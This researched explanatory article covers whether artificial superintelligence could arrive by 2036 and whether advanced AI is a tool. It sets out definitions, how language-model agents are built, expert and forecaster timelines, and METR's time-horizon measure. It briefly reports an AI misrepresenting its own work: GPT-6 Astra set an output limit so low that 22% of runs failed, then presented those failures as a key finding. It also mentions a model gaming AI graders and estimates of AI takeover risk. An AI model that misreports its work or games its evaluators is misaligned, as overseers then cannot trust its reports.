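# Whether artificial superintelligence could arrive within a decade, and whether advanced AI should be treated as a tool

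## What do superintelligence, tool and agent mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, from proving theorems to planning a company's strategy. Leading AI companies are working towards it, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could build it within ten years. People also disagree about whether advanced AI is a tool. Many regard AI as one, like a drill or a spreadsheet, which does only what its user wants. Others think the most capable systems no longer fit that description, or soon will not. People on every side of both disputes use the main terms loosely, so this section defines them.

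### Superintelligence

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this condition in *Superintelligence* (2014).

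Bostrom's own definition in that book is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because of the word "virtually", a machine that outdid everyone at everything except writing comic verse would qualify under Bostrom's definition but not under Good's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, used similar terms in its petition to halt the development of superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) quotes the petition as describing AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and a co-founder of the institute, gave CBS News a more extreme example, a mass of AIs that together are smarter than all 8 billion people. He meant it as a case that would certainly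 count, not as the minimum.

"Far", "greatly" and "significantly" don't specify how much better the machine has to be. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. If the median professional in a field has skill M and the best human has skill B, the AI needs a skill of B + 2(B − M).

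Suppose, for example, that the median doctor scores 50 points on a test of medical diagnosis and the best diagnostician alive scores 80. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, would score around 50 and do about as well as ordinary professionals in most other fields. The AI Futures Project uses the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI" for a system at least as good as the top experts at virtually everything. That system would score 80 or more, and would also match the best tax lawyer and the best chemist. A superintelligence would need to beat the best diagnostician by twice the 30-point gap between that person and the median doctor, which means scoring 140. A program that scored 140 at diagnosis but could do nothing else would not meet any of these definitions, because each requires ability across many fields.

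The formula is less exact than it looks, because few mental skills have a scale on which 30 points near the top mean the same as 30 points in the middle. The project also describes its conversion from skill at AI research to general skill as very rough. Still, the formula usefully distinguishes being as good as the best person from being far better, two levels that public debate often confuses.

A forecast is close to useless without a definition of what it predicts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Definitions also differ in current debate. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, by which he meant an AI that can take over AI research or do all digital work. The AI Futures Project places both of those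 abilities below superintelligence. In its simulations, getting from there to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes has to wait for more computing power.

Judgments of current systems vary for the same reason. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), Ethan Mollick took AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. By that standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2, which the company Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. His standard excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as he points out, most actual jobs. Two months earlier, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, had told CBS News that AI systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Some of their disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from measuring different things.

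"Within a decade" means by the end of 2036, counting from December 2026. The question is whether a working superintelligence, in roughly the AI Futures Project's sense, will exist by then, even if only inside the company that built it. Such a system could exist before it changes the physical world and before human decisions stop altering the course of events, and Mowshowitz rightly treats these as three separate dates.

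### Tools and agents

A tool is something that serves its user's purposes, has none of its own, and leaves responsibility with people. A spreadsheet meets all three conditions. A person uses it to prepare accounts, it has no goals of its own, and people are responsible for any errors in the accounts.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, adjusting as it goes. Someone correcting a customer database with a spreadsheet decides which entries are out of date, looks up the right details and types them in, but with an agent they can state the goal and leave those steps to the software. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its model GPT-6 Astra can work this way to fill out online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software, troubleshooting problems that appear on the screen.

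A system can be both an agent and a tool. "Agent" describes how it works, while "tool" describes whose purposes it serves and who is responsible for the result. Software that prepares and files a tax return without supervision is an agent. It is also a tool if it has no aim beyond the filing and an accountant is responsible for its errors. "Tool" becomes a less accurate description as jobs get longer, because more of what happens depends on choices the user neither made nor saw.

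The definitions above describe superintelligence by its abilities, and none specifies whose purposes such a system would serve. Good's condition that the machine be docile allows for a superintelligent tool. Kokotajlo also allows for one, and worries about it even if it works as intended. In a warning quoted by CBS News, he wrote that if companies do manage to control superintelligent systems, those systems will obey "a tiny handful of people".

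People who call AI a tool may mean any of three things. They may be describing present systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, as having no purposes of their own. They may be predicting that future systems, including much more capable ones, will have none either. Or they may be recommending that engineers, courts and users treat AI as an instrument, whatever is going on inside it, so that a person or company is always responsible for what it does.

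Each claim needs its own kind of support. Experiments on today's models provide direct evidence about the description but only indirect evidence about the prediction, because developers change their training methods from year to year. The recommendation depends on what would happen if people followed it, and someone can hold it while rejecting the description. For example, a lawyer might believe that an AI agent pursues goals and, for that reason, want its maker to be liable for the damage. Someone can also be sure that a chatbot is a mere instrument and still doubt that a superintelligence would be one.

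People often shift between claims without noticing. CBS News, for example, summarised the danger of superintelligence as one in which "the tools become increasingly difficult for people to control". This still calls the systems tools, although something its user cannot control has lost what made it a tool.

### How developers build a language-model agent

Most of the systems in this debate are language models with extra software around them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (2026) names pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the research areas behind the model, and other leading companies take much the same approach.

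Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). After "The capital of France is", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens. The training program applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if p was 1, about 0.7 if p was one half, and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The program then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts, computer code and patterns of argument all help to lower the penalty, so the model picks them up without anyone writing them in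 as rules.

A model at this stage continues text, which is different from doing what someone asks. Reinforcement learning narrows that gap. The model attempts a problem many times, and each attempt gets a score from an answer key for mathematics, a set of tests for a computer program, or a human rater or second model for an essay. The training program then changes the numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Through this training, models learn to write out long intermediate working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use similar methods for alignment, which here means getting the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

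The method rewards whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developer intended. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what its user wanted.

The last stage lets a model that produces text take actions. Ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, sends the model a task and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a web page, running a program or sending an email. When the model outputs one of these commands, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then issues another command, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the software stops it. The same setup lets one copy of a model assign parts of a task to other copies.

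How well an agent does therefore depends on both the model and its harness, the software around it. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a test of agents on personal errands. Meta's model Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with one harness and 38.1% with another. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 with the first harness and lost to it with the second. Overall, changing the model still had a larger effect than changing the harness.

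### What these systems can do in December 2026

At their best, current agents do work that would take a team of specialists a long time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working continuously for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen. Mollick asked the same model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this, but the model succeeded on the first try and included six games. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

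Agents do less well on errands that require common sense. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts in ShellBench, where they had to work through emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing messages. In 79.5% of cases they failed to allow for a school pickup. GPT-6 Astra, which scored best, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. On paid freelance projects, agents started low but are improving quickly. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent in October 2025 produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since found that newer models complete substantially more of them.

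Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the most careful comparison with office work by testing models on its own staff's jobs. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one unaided attempt, with a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models earned 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. They count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

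Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the staff standard on any task. Those two models led the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record on that index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Benchmarks lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, as Naam also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, whereas the models Epoch tested did worst on work that required judgement. The models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

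## When do experts and forecasters expect superintelligence, and how good is their record?

Forecasts of superintelligence, or of the milestones just below it, now range from 2027 to well past 2050. Most of the late dates come from large panels of experts. The early ones come from company leaders and a few people who follow AI full time, several of whom moved their dates much earlier in November 2026. The large surveys mostly ask about AI that matches or somewhat exceeds human ability, so respondents' dates for superintelligence should be later than the survey dates.

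### What panels of experts expect

The most detailed current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitics.

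The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

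Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. After allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). These results are approximate because they multiply medians from separate questions, but the typical expert in spring 2026 probably gave AGI less than a one-in-five chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and superintelligence a lower chance.

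The institute gave no AGI date for the public, but the public's other answers suggest it would have been later. Asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, which is roughly what believers in superintelligence expect of it. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts, while the public's had hardly changed.

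### How much the wording matters

The panel's first report misstated a widely discussed result. Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what the heads of AI companies were predicting. But the institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of events.

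The 23% is the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid", and nobody can convert it into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how sure each expert was. Suppose Ann is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer 23, although Ann is sure that most of the panel will not call progress rapid. The pseudonymous blogger titotal raised the problem with the institute, which corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Titotal then published a full account in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question also had no option below "slow", a scenario in which AI could already do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours.

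Wording had a much larger effect in the 2023 survey of AI academics mentioned in the previous section. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the forecasts that 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues gave that October. Those asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined forecast that reached 50% in 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast of those asked reached 50% in 2116.

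An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates are about 70 years apart, but they point to differences in how the questions were set up. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, those asked about occupations had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a hard case first may have made them more cautious.

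The forecasts even depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Respondents who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

The same researchers also estimated when AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions, which is close to superintelligence. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of machines that could do every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. So in 2023 the typical AI researcher thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away and did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly. The survey is now out of date, since its respondents had seen nothing later than the first year of ChatGPT.

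### Markets, company leaders and individual forecasters

Users of online forecasting platforms have tended to give earlier dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) reports forecasts from April 2025 on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold, a prediction market. On both, the median year for AGI was 2031, and the single most likely year was around 2027. The median was later because the forecasts had a long tail of later dates. These figures are 20 months old and concern AGI as the platforms define it.

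Leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but their definitions vary widely. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the company was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and would have it "within the next couple years". He meant AI able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, but he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

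Some independent forecasters publish a range of dates, which is more useful than a single year. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He includes the early dates because AI might speed up its own development, and the late ones because computing power might run short or current methods might have a weakness nobody has noticed. He says he doesn't know how fast self-improvement would go, and he thinks nobody else does either.

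Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. He became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. Even then, his own median was later than the scenario. By January 2026 he was saying "around 2030", and the project's new model pointed to superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his median for an automated coder (an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described their dates as only slightly earlier than before.

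### The changes of November 2026

On 5 November, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He and his colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The METR estimate had surprised them. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November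 below 4%.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast at almost the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. The AI he describes is at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That standard corresponds to a score of 80 in the diagnosis example from the previous section, well below the 140 that the AI Futures Project requires for superintelligence.

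Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3", provided that nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he was speaking only for himself. In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he also put the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can.

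Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but warned against overdoing them. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

Others did not change their views. Ramez Naam argues that new records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally contradict the short forecasts. On Naam's reading, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI forecasts for decades, considers language models deeply flawed imitators and thinks the idea that AGI is close is a mistaken bet. Mother Jones'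 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear a takeover by AI, most think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

### How older forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been too early as well as too late. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that supercomputers would match the human brain's computing power by 2010 and cheap personal computers would by 2030. Supercomputers passed his threshold on schedule, but human-level intelligence did not come with it. Since the 1990s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in 2005 he also predicted a "singularity", a transformation of human life by far greater machine intelligence,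 in 2045. Many AI researchers once thought his 2029 date absurdly early. It is now later than Kokotajlo's, though it is too soon to tell whether Kurzweil was right.

Since 2020, most of the notable errors have been in the other direction. That year Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a report estimating how much computation it would take to train AI capable of transforming the economy. She based her estimates on biological anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and her median date for the arrival of such AI was about 2050. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

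The academics' headline date moved almost as abruptly. In the 2016 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, which suggests that respondents had earlier given too little weight to what language models might do. But Grace and colleagues also asked about particular abilities, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and those dates came forward by only one year on average. Of the 18 tasks already in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates by 2023. The distant headline date seems to have changed with the mood of the field more than the detailed forecasts did.

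### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts that resolve within a few years are a fairer test because they can be checked. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) acknowledged. In late 2025, the LEAP experts' median forecast for the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The leap was smaller than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

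The most striking miss was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Little more than a year later, an OpenAI system solved one in 88 hours, as Patel recounts. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but the median expert had seen a 40% chance that AI would not achieve this by 2040, and it did so twice within 15 months.

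The people with the shortest timelines did better on this kind of question. Epoch AI graded 421 forecasters on their predictions for the end of 2025. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
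| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Those who expected machines to outdo people by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ in this way. Lifland's median for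 AGI was around 2031 at the time, while Erdil expects it to take several decades.

*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress for 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its numbers with events and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. The figure depends on the method of averaging, because progress on the typical individual prediction was at 84% of the predicted pace but some whole categories were far behind. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, whereas the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of 85%. AI also helped with programming less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate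 of how much it was helping at the start of 2025.

Although the forecasters graded their own predictions, they reached an unfavorable result and revised their dates accordingly. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

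### Selection and incentives

Each group has reasons to favor a particular forecast. Heads of AI companies have better information than outsiders because they see unreleased models, but they also raise enormous sums on the promise of AGI. Warnings about AGI can help these companies too, just as optimism can. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that people who warn of imminent AGI have given the companies free publicity and helped convince governments that language models are vital to national survival.

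People who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to make a career of studying it, and those who do tend to know one another. Christiano and Cotra are married, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The forecasts of November 2026 are therefore not independent, and treating them as separate support for an early date would count much of the same evidence several times. Lifland and his colleagues say the METR report was their biggest reason for changing their minds. Christiano and Patel cite it too, though both also gave heavy weight to progress in mathematics. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay.

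Experts on panels have less at stake, which gives them less reason to be biased but also less reason to follow every new model. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its experts for their prominence, as the people policymakers would consult, rather than for their accuracy, and many of them know only one part of the subject well. Superforecasters have proved accurate, but mostly on geopolitical questions about the near future, where the safest guess is usually that little will change. That habit makes their forecasts less reliable when a technology improves several-fold in a year. Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Marcus has argued for more than two decades that the field is on the wrong track, so reversing his position would hurt his reputation more than it would most people's.

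Even people close to the AI companies can underestimate how fast AI will progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who studies this question, had expected AI to speed up its own development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Christiano says the most obvious error in his own predictions has been expecting things to move more slowly than they did.

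### Do past underestimates justify earlier dates now?

Experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI on one test after another, which is a good argument against the late median forecasts for AGI. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. The LEAP forecasts of AGI come from spring 2026, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem. In the same survey, the median forecasts for the length of task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This record now gives experts good reason to put AGI well before 2050.

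The argument is weaker for superintelligence. Nearly all the underestimates concern problems whose answers a computer or a referee can check. The forecasters in Epoch AI's study who did well on such problems disagreed among themselves as much as anyone about the remaining progress toward superintelligence. Forecasters have no comparable record of underestimating progress on messy work with unclear goals, and Naam's figures suggest that some have overestimated it.

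The argument also doesn't support those who already have early dates. The record of *AI 2027* up to July 2026 is, if anything, a reason for its authors to push their dates back. They moved their dates earlier because, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. Anthropic removed the most important evidence for that estimate before publication. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small rise in the pace of its own models.

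The record therefore supports a higher chance of AGI by 2036 than the panel's spring figures, which imply one in five or less. It also supports treating superintelligence by then as a serious possibility. It gives much less support to a forecast of 2027, which rests on a few months of evidence about one company. The people who know that evidence best disagree about whether the chance is above one half.

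## How does a forecasting model turn trends into a date?

A trend-based forecasting model starts with a quantity that has grown steadily, such as computing power. Forecasters choose the level at which that quantity would correspond to a milestone in AI, then extend the trend to estimate when it will reach that level. They can usually measure the trend, at least roughly, but they mostly have to guess the level.

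### Anchoring the date to the human brain

The oldest method compares computers with brains. The forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs per second, extends the trend in computing power, and finds the year when computers reach that speed. According to a history of such forecasts by the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec used this method to reach a date of 2010, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the method around 2000 and, like Ray Kurzweil, arrived at the late 2020s.

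A machine as fast as a brain still has to learn, so Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation the training would take. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate, it performs about 10^24 in the first thirty years of life, or roughly a billion seconds. AI companies have already used more computation than this to train single models without producing AGI. Cotra also considered much higher requirements, because machine learning needs far more examples than a child does.

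She then treated better algorithms as extra hardware. If a company trains a model with four times as much computation and methods three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen twelvefold. In the forecasting model, AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, keep the brain-based requirement but also account for AI speeding up the research. They divide AI research into many tasks. The forecaster estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, total research effort grows. An equation from growth economics estimates how much that effort improves algorithms, assuming each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the calculation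 repeats until AI does all of them.

Davidson's model gave 2040 with his original settings. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, and these forecasts do look better than most others of their time. But Moravec changed his date by thirty years in little more than a decade, and nobody has shown that an artificial system needs about as much computation as a brain.

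### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure doesn't rely on a comparison with the human brain.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes human professionals. METR hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it estimates the length. Each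 AI model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR next fits a curve to each model's results. The formula, set out in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

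Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, its chance of success is 75% on a two-hour task and 37% on a thirty-hour one.

Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people when they succeed, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have an even chance at every 12-hour task. In METR's first set of tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

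| Model and release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | roughly 16 hours, at the limit of reliable measurement |

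On the enlarged set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Also using these tasks, a METR employee calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the pace from 2019 to 2025 would have led to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Mythos Preview was close to that by May.

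### Why long tasks are hard to measure

By early 2026, METR's test suite had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. People had been timed completing only five of those 31. METR estimated how long the other 26 would take, and in its own analysis, one estimate in five was wrong by more than a factor of four.

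Small choices therefore have large effects. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. If METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon would fall to nine hours, even though the model's record would have improved. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises its estimate of success on long tasks.

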